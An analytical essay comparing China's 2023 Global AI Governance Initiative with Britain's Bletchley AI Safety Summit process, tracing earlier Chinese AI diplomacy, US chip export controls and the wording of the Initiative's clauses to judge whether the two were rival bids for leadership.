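# China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley summits as rival bids for leadership

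## The two projects and how to tell whether they were rivals

In the autumn of 2023 China and Britain each put forward a plan for governing artificial intelligence across borders. China published a short statement of principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative), and favoured building an AI institution within the United Nations. Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the dangers of the most advanced AI models. Because China took part in both projects, two weeks apart, analysts disagreed about what Beijing wanted. It may have shared the fears voiced at Bletchley, or it may have adopted the language of AI risk to stay in the talks while it built an alternative aimed at developing countries.

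Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 in his opening speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing meeting for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) grouped the proposals under development, security and governance. The Initiative's stated audience was every government, but the full text, which the ministry published as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), included a separate clause offering developing countries assistance and calling for them to have a larger voice in rule-making. On 23 October, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General with a covering letter, which the UN circulated as *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

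Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had announced his summit more than four months earlier, on 7 June. He promised in the press release that Britain would "stand together with our allies to lead the way" (UK government, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Five days later, he said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation as well as its intellectual one (Sunak, *PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). The summit met on 1 and 2 November to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI" (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). Britain planned for only about 100 participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The signatories agreed to meet again in 2024. The later summits, with the declarations and bodies that came out of them, make up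 the Bletchley process.

"Frontier AI" was the host's term for the summit's subject. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models", so the systems it covers change each year. In 2023 these were mainly the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, the examples in the government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*. British officials singled out two dangers from such models: misuse, for instance by someone planning a biological or cyber attack, and loss of human control over them. They left bias, misinformation and job losses to other international bodies and national governments.

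That choice is an example of risk framing, presenting AI chiefly as a source of severe danger that calls for international action. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It also welcomes AI's benefits and offers developing countries some encouragement, so the framing is a matter of emphasis.

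Diplomats refer to those developing countries, in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, as the Global South. China counts itself among them, though the British government ranked China second in AI in its press release, behind the United States and ahead of Britain.

### What a bid for leadership consists of

A state bids for leadership in international rule-making when it tries to get other states to adopt rules it has shaped, through arrangements it has also shaped. Such a bid has four parts: setting the agenda, choosing the venue, winning followers, and building and funding institutions. A government can do well at one and badly at another.

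Setting the agenda means deciding which problems get priority. Britain put misuse and loss of control first. China also asked for safeguards against risk, but alongside equal access to the technology and opposition to trade barriers, the last of these clearly aimed at American controls on advanced chips. A government that wins this part of the contest can find its concerns repeated in documents it did not help draft.

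The venue determines who takes part and how they decide. A host who chooses the guests can keep a meeting small and technical, as Britain did. In the UN General Assembly, every member has one vote, and developing countries are the majority. Soon after Xi's speech, Sihao Huang, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, made this point in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*. Huang contrasted the UN with two groups in which developing countries have no such weight: the G7, made up of seven rich democracies, and the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy economies.

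The political scientist Stefan Schirm studied rising powers that failed to achieve their announced ambitions, including states that sought permanent seats on the UN Security Council. *Leaders in need of followers* (Schirm 2010) argued that leadership works only if others accept it. Potential followers support a project only if it includes their own interests and ideas, according to the summary of his research on Ruhr University Bochum's *Emerging Powers* page. Signing a non-binding declaration is therefore weak evidence of following, since it requires almost nothing of the signatory. Changing a law, voting against a powerful partner or joining an organization that charges dues is stronger evidence because it requires more.

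Institutions also cost money, because someone has to keep paying for secretariat staff, testing laboratories or training courses after a summit ends. By June 2023 Sunak had committed £100 million to an expert taskforce on AI safety. A list of principles with no budget is a much weaker bid on this count, whatever its merits as a text.

Two bids are rivals only to the extent that one succeeds at the other's expense, and in 2023 that was less obvious than the timing suggests. A government could endorse both, and China's attendance at Bletchley could serve both Beijing and London. Britain needed China's help because several G7 leaders planned to stay away. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit opened, argued that Chinese attendance would strengthen Britain's claim to a role in global AI governance.

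### Choosing a forum and creating a new one

International relations scholars have terms for what states do when they dislike existing arrangements. Forum shopping means choosing, among existing bodies, the one most likely to give the result a state wants. Competitive regime creation means setting up a new body or set of rules to challenge an existing one. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, treat forum shopping as one aspect of a wider pattern in which coalitions use one multilateral institution against another. In "regime shifting", a related term they use, a coalition moves to another forum and uses it to challenge the rules or reduce the authority of the one it left.

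Their example of a shift is patents. In the 1980s American companies wanted stricter protection for intellectual property in developing countries. The natural forum was the World Intellectual Property Organization, but each country had one vote there, and developing countries were pressing for lower standards. The United States and other rich countries took the issue to the world trade negotiations instead, where they had more leverage because a country that refused the package risked losing the benefits of tariff cuts. The resulting 1994 agreement set minimum standards that governments could enforce through the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure.

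Renewable energy is a case where states created a new body. Western governments had set up the International Energy Agency in 1974, after the first oil shock, and it worked mainly on fossil fuels. Germany, supported by Denmark and Spain, concluded that the agency would never properly lead on renewables. In January 2009, 75 states signed up to a separate International Renewable Energy Agency, despite resistance from the older agency's secretariat and the United States. Four years later the new agency had well over 100 signatories, including the United States and all but two of the older agency's other members. The older agency also seems to have grown more positive about renewable energy, so a challenger can succeed by changing the existing body as well as by replacing it.

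In Morse and Keohane's account, the path to open contest begins when a dissatisfied coalition fails to change an institution from inside. The coalition then needs an outside option, meaning another body it could use or the means to build one. If the institution's defenders believe the threat to leave and nobody vetoes reform, they usually adapt and the challenge never happens. Open contest becomes possible when the defenders do not believe the threat, or when a member or bureaucracy blocks reform. Powerful states have outside options more often than weak ones, but they still often prefer a multilateral route because it brings them supporters and legitimacy.

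Morse and Keohane's definition sets three conditions: an institution with established rules already exists, a dissatisfied coalition shifts its activity to a different institution, and the two institutions' rules conflict or the challenger's rules significantly modify the incumbent's. The Initiative could not have been a challenge to the Bletchley process by this definition on the day Xi announced it, because the summit had not yet met and had no rules.

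Other international bodies were already working on AI governance. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) describes a weak "regime complex", a loose set of overlapping institutions that mostly work separately. It included the OECD's 2019 principles, a recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 UNESCO members adopted in 2021, and a process that the G7 began in 2023. China's preference for the UN looks like forum shopping. Britain's decision to hold its own summit does too, or comes close to it, although British officials said they meant the summit to complement existing work.

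Calling China's later actions competitive regime creation requires evidence of a new body, a coalition behind it, and rules or a mission that conflicted with what the Bletchley process had established by then.

### Three readings of China's conduct

Whether the projects competed is a separate question from why China acted as it did. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that after Bletchley it remained to be seen whether China's actions reflected "genuine concern or simply geopolitical maneuvering".

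On the strategic reading, China used risk language mainly to gain access and standing while it built an alternative. Chinese officials had often expressed concern that others would shut their country out of international rule-making, and signing the declaration kept China involved without placing new requirements on it. Huang saw China echoing British and American proposals on testing and risk management while using the Initiative to defend its sovereignty and its supply of technology. Later commentators who share this reading stress the audience China was addressing. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an American security journal, credits Beijing with gaining diplomatic ground in developing countries through lofty talk of inclusiveness. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, a commentary in The Strategist on a speech Xi gave in 2026, grants with some irony that he "said all the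 right words".

The sincere-concern reading is that China took part because its government worried about the same dangers as the other participants. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s, well before any British summit. An earlier Carnegie commentary (2024) reports that the highest levels of China's leadership had also grown increasingly wary of catastrophic risks. MIRI, an American research nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, has collected official Chinese statements, including passages of the Initiative, in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

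A third possibility, the separate-tracks reading, is that the Initiative grew out of older Chinese diplomacy and owed little to Bletchley. At the launch, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented it as part of an effort that already included Xi's Global Development, Global Security and Global Civilization Initiatives. The ministry had a reason to do so, since no government likes to appear to be answering another's invitation. But outside analysts also see continuity, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) looks to China's earlier cyber diplomacy for insight into its ambitions in global governance.

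The three readings lead to different expectations about evidence that anyone can look up.

| What to check | Strategic reading | Sincere-concern reading | Separate-tracks reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk language in Chinese domestic policy | Rare, or without duties for Chinese companies | Backed by rules, testing and research money | No clear expectation |
| Risk language in venues without Western states | Fades | Persists | Repeats the stock phrases of earlier Chinese diplomacy |
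| Age of the Initiative's clauses | Risk clauses appear only after Britain announced its summit | Risk clauses follow warnings from Chinese scientists | Most clauses are older than the British plan |

None of these checks is as simple as it looks. China's domestic rules are hard to interpret because *anquan* means both safety and security, so a rule on "AI *anquan*" may concern runaway systems, hacking or politically sensitive content. Only the first two relate to the fears raised at Bletchley, so one has to find out what an official test covers. In 2024 Sheehan suggested that a more telling sign would be whether Beijing created a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

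Comparing statements across venues raises a different difficulty, because almost every diplomatic text on AI now mentions risk. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same pairing of opportunities and risks in a UN resolution on sustainable development and in the Bletchley Declaration, so a mention of risk alone proves little. It matters more whether Chinese officials speak of catastrophic misuse or loss of control when they address the BRICS group of emerging economies or the G77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN. Even if they don't, the reason might only be that the audience cared more about electricity and computing power.

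Every clause of the Initiative predates the Bletchley summit by at least two weeks, so the more useful dividing line is 7 June 2023, when Sunak announced his plan for the summit. A clause that has a Chinese precedent from before that day cannot be a reply to the British summit, though it could still be a reply to earlier Western principles. The precedent also doesn't settle China's motive for including the clause, since a government can use a familiar phrase for a new purpose.

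More than one reading of China's motives can be true. Huw Roberts, an Oxford researcher, writes in *China's ambitions for global AI governance* (2024) that Chinese policymakers in early 2023 were growing more concerned about the dangers of cutting-edge systems and also feared being pushed further to the margins. Roberts sees the resulting policy as a reaction to events more than a show of strength. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025), a Dutch research centre, also finds both ambition and fear of isolation, and adds that many actors contest AI policy within China. A scientist afraid of losing control of AI and a diplomat seeking votes at the UN could both have favoured the same sentence in a policy document.

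Outsiders have no record of what Xi and his advisers said to one another about Bletchley and must infer their motives from texts and conduct. Actions that required a sacrifice deserve more weight than words. Britain's motives call for the same caution. In a speech largely about attracting technology firms, Sunak told his London audience that leading on AI also meant leading on AI safety. Neither his ambition nor Xi's shows that their worries about AI were insincere.

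## Chinese AI diplomacy and the British summit plan before October 2023

China had been proposing international rules for digital technology for almost three years when Sunak announced his summit. Its first proposal came on 8 September 2020, when Wang Yi, then foreign minister, launched an eight-point Global Initiative on Data Security. The United States was then urging other governments to keep Chinese suppliers such as Huawei out of their telecoms networks, arguing that Beijing could use the equipment to spy. Wang responded with rules meant to apply to all countries. Under the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020), companies should not build hidden access points into their products, and governments should not carry out mass surveillance of other states or take data stored abroad without the other state's permission. Governments should also keep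 the supply chain for digital equipment open. DigiChina's *Translation* (2020), a commentary by a Stanford University project, linked these principles to "cyber sovereignty", China's older doctrine that each state should govern the internet within its own borders.

China turned to AI fifteen months later, on 13 December 2021, when it submitted a paper on military AI to a Geneva conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Li Song, the ambassador who presented the paper, called it China's first proposal for regulating military AI, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2021).

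The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) already contained much of what China would later say about civilian AI. It called for weapons to stay under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. It urged governments to avoid the premature use of technologies that might cause serious harm, and said that no state should use a lead in AI to undermine another's sovereignty. The last clause said that rich countries should help poorer ones govern AI, and that governments should stop "overstretching the notion of national security" and remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology.

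None of this bound the Chinese army, and opinions were mixed on whether Beijing would honour such texts after signing them. In the same month CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from an American research organization, noted that China had accepted UNESCO's AI guidelines, which reject mass surveillance and social scoring, but called it unlikely that China would dismantle its own surveillance programme.

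Risk also came up where no Western government was present. In June 2022 China hosted the annual summit of BRICS, which then consisted of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The Beijing Declaration (BRICS, 2022) listed the leaders' worries about AI: privacy, manipulation, bias, jobs and, last, "singularity", usually understood as the point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control. It also encouraged members to work toward a common approach to governing the technology. One word is weak evidence of alarm, but it could not have been a way for China to win a seat at a British summit, because the declaration came a year before Sunak's announcement and five months before the release of ChatGPT.

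### The American chip controls

China's complaint about barriers became far more pressing on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the chips that companies use to train large AI models. Exporters now needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, for any chip that reached set thresholds for both computing speed and the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. The exchange rate matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's A100, then the standard choice, reached both thresholds.

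The rules also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology, so a Chinese company could not get around them by ordering from Taiwan. They also cut off China's access to advanced chipmaking equipment and barred American citizens from helping its most advanced factories without a licence. Washington cited China's military modernization and human rights abuses as reasons. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies.

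Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a slightly altered chip that exchanged data slowly enough to fall below one threshold. Washington closed that gap in October 2023. China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organization should not judge national security measures. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, introduced their own restrictions in 2023.

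Earlier American measures had targeted particular Chinese companies, above all Huawei, while these controls were aimed at the whole country's capacity to build frontier AI. They explain much of Beijing's suspicion of talk about shared rules, since several of the governments proposing to jointly manage the dangers of the most powerful models were also trying to keep China from building them.

The effect on Chinese wording showed within six weeks. On 16 November China submitted a second paper, on AI ethics, at another meeting under the same weapons convention, as Xinhua (2022) reported. In the 2021 text, China had asked governments to remove barriers. The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) opposed "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development". The accusation of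 malice was new, though the paper did not name the United States and officials may have drafted the line before October.

The paper, published two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, also extended the demand for human control, which China had applied to weapons a year earlier, to AI in general. It called on governments to make sure that developers kept AI "always under the control of humans", to plan for worst-case scenarios and to set up early-warning systems. It also said that each country should write ethical rules suited to its own conditions, which protects Beijing's freedom to regulate as it likes.

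### How a Chinese "global initiative" grows

By October 2023, China routinely presented itself as a supplier of ideas for world order by announcing global initiatives. Xi announced the Global Development Initiative in September 2021, the Global Security Initiative in April 2022 and the Global Civilization Initiative in March 2023. In the first, China promised faster progress on the UN's goals for 2030. In the second, it defended sovereignty and rejected military blocs and unilateral sanctions, and in the third it asked countries not to impose their values or political models on others.

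The development initiative is the clearest example of the usual sequence because China's foreign ministry has documented it closely. Xi proposed it in a speech to the UN General Assembly, and China circulated a short concept paper the same month. In January 2022 Chinese diplomats in New York set up a Group of Friends, the UN's name for an informal caucus of countries that back a cause. Xi hosted leaders from 18 developing and emerging countries that June and announced 32 practical measures. A list of 50 projects followed in September, then a promotion centre within China's aid agency, then an international network of such centres.

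China also pledged to add $1 billion to a $3 billion fund for cooperation with developing countries, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Progress Report on the Global Development Initiative* (2023). The ministry counted 20,000 training places in about a year and judged that half of the 32 measures were complete or producing results.

The Group of Friends had more than 70 members by July 2023 (China Diplomacy, *Group of Friends of the GDI*, 2023), a large audience for any later Chinese proposal. The group has grown slowly since, to an official count of just over 80 in April 2026 (Zhang, *China charts progress of Global Development Initiative*, 2026).

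Not every initiative follows the sequence to its end. China turned its 2020 data security initiative into joint statements with the League of Arab States and with five Central Asian governments. AsiaGlobal Online's *China's Data Security Cooperation Initiatives and Their Implications* notes that the Central Asian version explicitly invokes the UN and international law, which none of Wang's original eight points did. But by DigiChina's count of meetings and speeches, Chinese officials promoted the initiative markedly less in 2021 than in the months after its launch. An initiative's announcement is therefore a poor guide to how much effort Beijing will put into it.

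China first brought AI into its series of global initiatives in July 2022, when its *Working Paper of the People's Republic of China on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) placed military AI under the Global Security Initiative, then three months old. The more important text is *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), which the Chinese government released in February 2023. In it, China offered to help establish "an international mechanism with broad participation" for AI security, with frameworks and standards based on wide agreement. It also describes the UN as the main platform for global security governance. China had committed itself in writing to some kind of international AI body almost four months before Britain announced a summit, though the clause is one of twenty and gives no date, budget or design.

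### What the G7 had begun and what Britain wanted to add

At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders agreed to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a working group on generative AI. Its agenda included copyright, transparency and disinformation. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller group of mostly democratic countries, were to help. China did not belong to the G7 or either of these organisations. In September the G7's digital ministers promised guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI, and the G7 published both on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit.

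As a member of the G20, China had endorsed AI principles in 2019 that drew on the OECD's. But it had no place in the talks where rich democracies were turning such principles into instructions for companies. Japan, which chaired the G7 in 2023, also described AI in terms that Beijing would find hard to accept. Its minister told the UN Security Council that July that AI should conform to "our democratic values" and should not be "a tool for rulers".

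Britain already belonged to the G7 but wanted a separate summit, partly out of fear of AI. The UK government's press release of 7 June noted that dozens of experts had compared the danger from AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons the week before. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May. The summit's stated task was to agree on measures for evaluating and monitoring the gravest risks, which went beyond the G7's Hiroshima agenda.

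Britain also had an industrial motive. Much of the same press release reads like an investment brochure, with the summit as its centrepiece. In it, the government valued Britain's AI sector at £3.7 billion, with 50,000 jobs, promised £900 million for computing power and welcomed the London offices that OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened. It also announced that Palantir, an American data company, would put its European AI headquarters in Britain.

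Brexit also left Britain without a vote on the European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious AI law then under negotiation, and without a seat in the council where the United States and the EU discussed technology policy. The government argued that leaving the EU let it act faster. Ada Derana's *UK to host world's first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a news report on Sunak's trip to Washington, described him as struggling to show that Britain still mattered.

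Sunak wanted Britain to be the home of AI regulation and to host a global regulator, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023). That spring, three founders of OpenAI had proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. The location and membership of any such body would matter a great deal. The British and Chinese plans conflicted on this point, since Sunak spoke in Washington of working with "likeminded allies" while China had asked for broad participation. Britain's later decision to invite China softened the conflict.

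### The Security Council in July and BRICS in August

Britain and China both set out their positions on 18 July 2023 at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, which Britain convened as council president. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, told members about the planned summit and promised to involve the widest possible coalition and to build on existing bodies, including UNESCO, the OECD and the Hiroshima process.

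At the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a "central coordinating role" for the UN and full participation by developing countries. He asked governments to prevent "risks beyond human control" and ensure that people could press a "pause button" at critical moments. He accused certain developed countries of seeking "technological hegemony" through "exclusive small clubs" and of maliciously obstructing others' progress. He did not mention the summit. Zhang traced these positions to the two papers from Geneva and the security concept paper, and repeated the offer of an international mechanism.

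Set beside the three earlier texts, his speech contains little that is new.

| Chinese text | Sovereignty | Human control | Technology restrictions | Role of the UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data security initiative, 2020 | States govern their own data, and others need permission to obtain it | Not covered | Keep supply chains open | Absent from the eight points |
| Military AI paper, 2021 | No use of an AI lead against another state's sovereignty | Weapons under human control, with suspension possible at any time | Remove "man-made barriers" | Not named; a "universal international regime" |
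| AI ethics paper, 2022 | Ethical rules suited to each country's conditions | All AI under human control | No "exclusive groups" or "malicious obstruction" | Not named in the recommendations; an agreement with wide participation |
| Security Council statement, 2023 | Governance systems suited to each country's conditions | A "pause button" at critical moments | No "small clubs" or "technological barriers" | A "central coordinating role" |

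China's position on the UN's role, shown in the last column, changed most. China had submitted its two AI papers at UN meetings, but neither asked the UN to run anything. By July 2023, six weeks after Sunak's announcement, it wanted the organization to coordinate AI governance. Britain's plan may have prompted this request, but Guterres is at least as likely a cause. He had just told the Council that the UN was the ideal place for global standards and that he welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI. Zhang said many of the Secretary-General's proposals deserved study, a polite response that committed China to nothing. Brazil's ambassador named the General Assembly as the best forum, so China was not alone in preferring a universal body.

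Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences whom the Council had invited to give a personal view, gave the strongest warning by a Chinese speaker that day. He said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. Zhang thanked him but went no further than warning of loss of control and misuse by terrorists. Comparing their statements helps show how much of the scientists' concern had reached official diplomacy by then.

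Five weeks later, on 23 August, Xi spoke at the BRICS summit in Johannesburg. In *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, Xi (2023) said the members had agreed to launch an AI study group soon, within a BRICS research institute on communications networks. He wanted them to "jointly fend off risks" and develop frameworks and standards to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable". Later in the speech, he condemned countries that formed exclusive groups and presented "their own rules as international norms".

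Xi still mentioned AI risk at BRICS, where no Western states were present, as we would expect if the concern were sincere, but he used only a stock phrase and named no particular danger. His proposal also fits poorly with his complaint about small clubs, because it would have five governments write AI standards, even though BRICS invited six more countries to join the next day.

### What was already in place by October

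This record is good evidence for the separate-tracks reading as far as content is concerned. Human control, help for developing countries, opposition to technology barriers and an international body for AI all appear in Chinese texts from before 7 June 2023. The Initiative's opening lines also reuse older wording. The call for "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" appears in the 2021 military paper and goes back to a formula Xi introduced in 2014, while "equal emphasis on development and security" comes from the 2020 data initiative. The simplest strategic reading, in which Beijing picked up the vocabulary of risk after Britain offered a summit, does not fit these dates.

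China's earlier texts matched Britain's agenda less closely on the kind of risk. China's demands for human control had begun with weapons, and none of the texts dealt with the large general-purpose models that Britain had in mind. Chinese officials could have reused phrases from these texts at Bletchley, but they would have had to apply them to a new subject.

China's AI diplomacy was part of its rivalry with the West, even if it developed separately from Bletchley. Wang launched the data initiative during an American campaign against Chinese equipment, and the complaint about malicious obstruction followed the chip controls. If the Global AI Governance Initiative continued these earlier texts, it also continued a dispute over who may restrict technology and who writes the rules, so the separate-tracks and strategic readings overlap.

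The timing is harder to reconcile with the view that Bletchley played no part. In February 2023 Beijing gave AI one item in a long paper on security, but by October AI had its own initiative. ChatGPT's success could explain the change, as could the Hiroshima process, the approaching British summit, or the friendly audience and convenient date offered by the Belt and Road Forum. Nothing China published before October allows an outsider to choose among these explanations.

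## The text of China's Initiative, October 2023

Xi devoted two sentences to the Initiative in *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (Xi, 2023), a long speech about railways, ports and loans. He gave it at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023, ten years after he proposed the infrastructure programme. The speech listed eight steps to extend the programme and put AI under the fifth, on science and technology. Xi said China would present the Initiative at the Forum and was ready to talk with other countries and promote "sound, orderly and secure" AI development. He promised 350 billion yuan of financing from each of two state banks and 80 billion more for China's Silk Road Fund, but did not specify a sum for AI.

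Leaders and senior representatives of more than 20 countries attended. The guests listed in *Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the Third Belt and Road* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) include the presidents of Russia, Indonesia, Kenya and Chile and the prime ministers of Egypt, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Hungary. France, the only G7 country listed, sent a former prime minister. Guterres, who in July had welcomed calls for a UN body on AI, also spoke. The audience was well chosen for a government that wanted the UN to take charge of AI rules. *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (Kong, 2025) describes the Belt and Road as one of the platforms China uses to build agreement on AI governance.

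The Cyberspace Administration of China published the full text. The agency regulates and censors the country's internet and also regulates its AI services. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the publication to the day of the speech. The foreign ministry issued a summary that afternoon and posted the English text two days later. Neither the agency nor the ministry has said who drafted the text.

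### Eleven clauses in two languages

The English version has about 900 words, in three opening paragraphs and eleven unnumbered clauses. The third paragraph closely follows what Xi had told the BRICS leaders eight weeks earlier. In English, China "calls on" all countries to cooperate on risks and standards. The Chinese version, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), uses 我们重申 ("we reiterate"), which acknowledges the repetition.

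Several clauses would have caused little argument anywhere. China favours a "people-centered approach" in the first, along with the use of AI against climate change and biodiversity loss. The sixth covers privacy, and the seventh covers bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. The eighth, on ethics, comes almost word for word from the 2022 ethics paper, including the promise to address ethical concerns "in a timely manner". A government with ordinary data protection and anti-discrimination laws could say it already complied with most of these clauses. The tenth, which encourages countries to use AI to guard against AI's risks, has no counterpart in the earlier position papers.

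### Safety

The fifth clause contains most of what Huang thought Western observers would recognise as AI safety. China proposed a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk, with different rules for different categories. It also proposed "agile governance", in which regulators adjust the rules quickly as the technology changes. Developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, use accurate data and keep AI under human control at all times. They should also build systems that others can review, monitor and trace, so that an investigator could, for example, work back from a harmful output to its cause.

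The testing system is the main addition. In its 2022 paper, the Chinese government asked for AI products to be evaluated before use but did not grade the tests by risk. This clause is the most likely to have been borrowed, given the resemblance to Western proposals that Huang noticed, but the idea of sorting AI into regulatory tiers goes back to the 2021 military paper. To comply, a government would have to define the risk levels, choose the tests, appoint someone to run them and decide what happens to a model that fails, and China offered no guidance on any of these steps.

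In the third clause, on misuse, China asked countries to work together against terrorists, extremists and organised criminals who exploit AI, and asked major powers to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI. The quoted phrase comes from the 2021 paper, in which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also urged states not to seek absolute military advantage, a request the Initiative omits.

The Initiative omits several other safeguards and is usually weaker than the earlier texts. The strongest language came three months before it, in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), which called for keeping the technology from becoming a "runaway wild horse".

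| Safeguard | Earlier Chinese texts | The Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | For weapons in 2021, for all AI from 2022 | Kept |
| Tests graded by risk | General calls for evaluation | New |
| Planning for worst cases | 2022 ethics paper | Absent |
| Early-warning system | 2022 ethics paper, May 2023 digital paper, July 2023 statement | Absent |
| Avoiding premature use of dangerous technology | 2021 and 2022 papers, May 2023 digital paper | Absent |
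| Ability to stop a system | Weapons in 2021, AI in general in July 2023 | Absent |
| Who must act on developers' conduct | Governments "should require" safeguards (2022, May 2023) | Developers "should" adopt them |

Because of the difference in the last row, a government that let a company ignore the safeguards would itself be at fault under the 2022 wording, but under the Initiative only the company would be.

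China also set no threshold of computing power or capability at which testing would begin, and proposed no inspections, reporting or deadlines. No clause mentions large general-purpose models, engineered pandemics or cyberattacks. China came closest in this episode to linking the Initiative to a particular catastrophe when its ambassador to the UN asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text under five agenda items, one of which was the Biological Weapons Convention.

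These omissions lend some support to the strategic reading, under which China would talk less about danger when its audience is mainly from developing countries. The stronger phrases came from UN meetings in Geneva and New York, with Western diplomats present. But China also sent the shorter text to the UN, five days after the Forum, and its drafters had to leave things out to cover eleven subjects in 900 words. They still included human control, which is the demand closest to the fears behind Bletchley.

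Huang also noted that the Initiative's English text translates *anquan* as "secure", while earlier English versions had used "safe", and thought the change might signal a turn to more pragmatic concerns. This is doubtful, because the English text of Xi's BRICS remarks in August already used "secure", and a foreign ministry paper in September went back to "safe". The translators do not seem to have followed a fixed rule.

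### Sovereignty and non-interference

The Initiative's second clause begins by stating that suppliers of AI products or services abroad should respect the other country's sovereignty and "strictly abide by" its laws. The Chinese version also says they should accept the jurisdiction of the other country's law (接受他国法律管辖), a phrase missing from the English. An American company with a chatbot in China would have to follow Chinese censorship rules, and a Chinese company in Europe would answer to European privacy regulators. Most governments already require this within their borders, so the clause places more demands on exporters than on states.

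In the rest of the clause, China opposed the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' politics and "social systems". The earlier papers had defended sovereignty against AI only in general terms. Huang noted that sovereignty had become a separate principle and expected it to become central to China's AI diplomacy.

The two versions differ here as well. The Chinese version opposes exploiting an *advantage* in AI technology (人工智能技术优势) for such purposes, which suggests that it is aimed at the countries in the lead. The English wording applies to anyone, including China. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that the Chinese government has used AI to produce disinformation, including during Taiwan's election in January 2024. Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory, so it could answer that the clause, which protects "other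 states", does not apply.

The ninth clause also protects sovereignty. China wanted countries to make decisions on AI by consensus, proceed gradually and respect "differences in policies and practices". Consensus would let any participant, including China, block a rule it disliked. In 2026, the Carnegie Endowment described China's vision as "state-centric" and thought Beijing was hoping for support from the Global South. Governments that want to keep control of their own internet have a reason to like these clauses, whatever they think of China.

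### Exclusive groups and technology barriers

In the fourth clause, China claimed "equal rights to develop and use AI" for every country, regardless of size, strength or political system. China also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and barriers that disrupt the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The Lowy Institute called this a "thinly veiled broadside at the United States".

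China had already opposed "technological monopoly and unilateral coercive measures" in *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance*, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published on 25 May 2023, thirteen days before Sunak announced his summit. That paper also accused unnamed countries of "maliciously" obstructing others, as China's 2022 ethics paper had. The Chinese text of the Initiative repeats the accusation twice, using the word 恶意, but the English version has no equivalent. Diplomats who relied on the English version therefore read a milder complaint than Chinese readers did. It is not known whether the translators meant to soften it.

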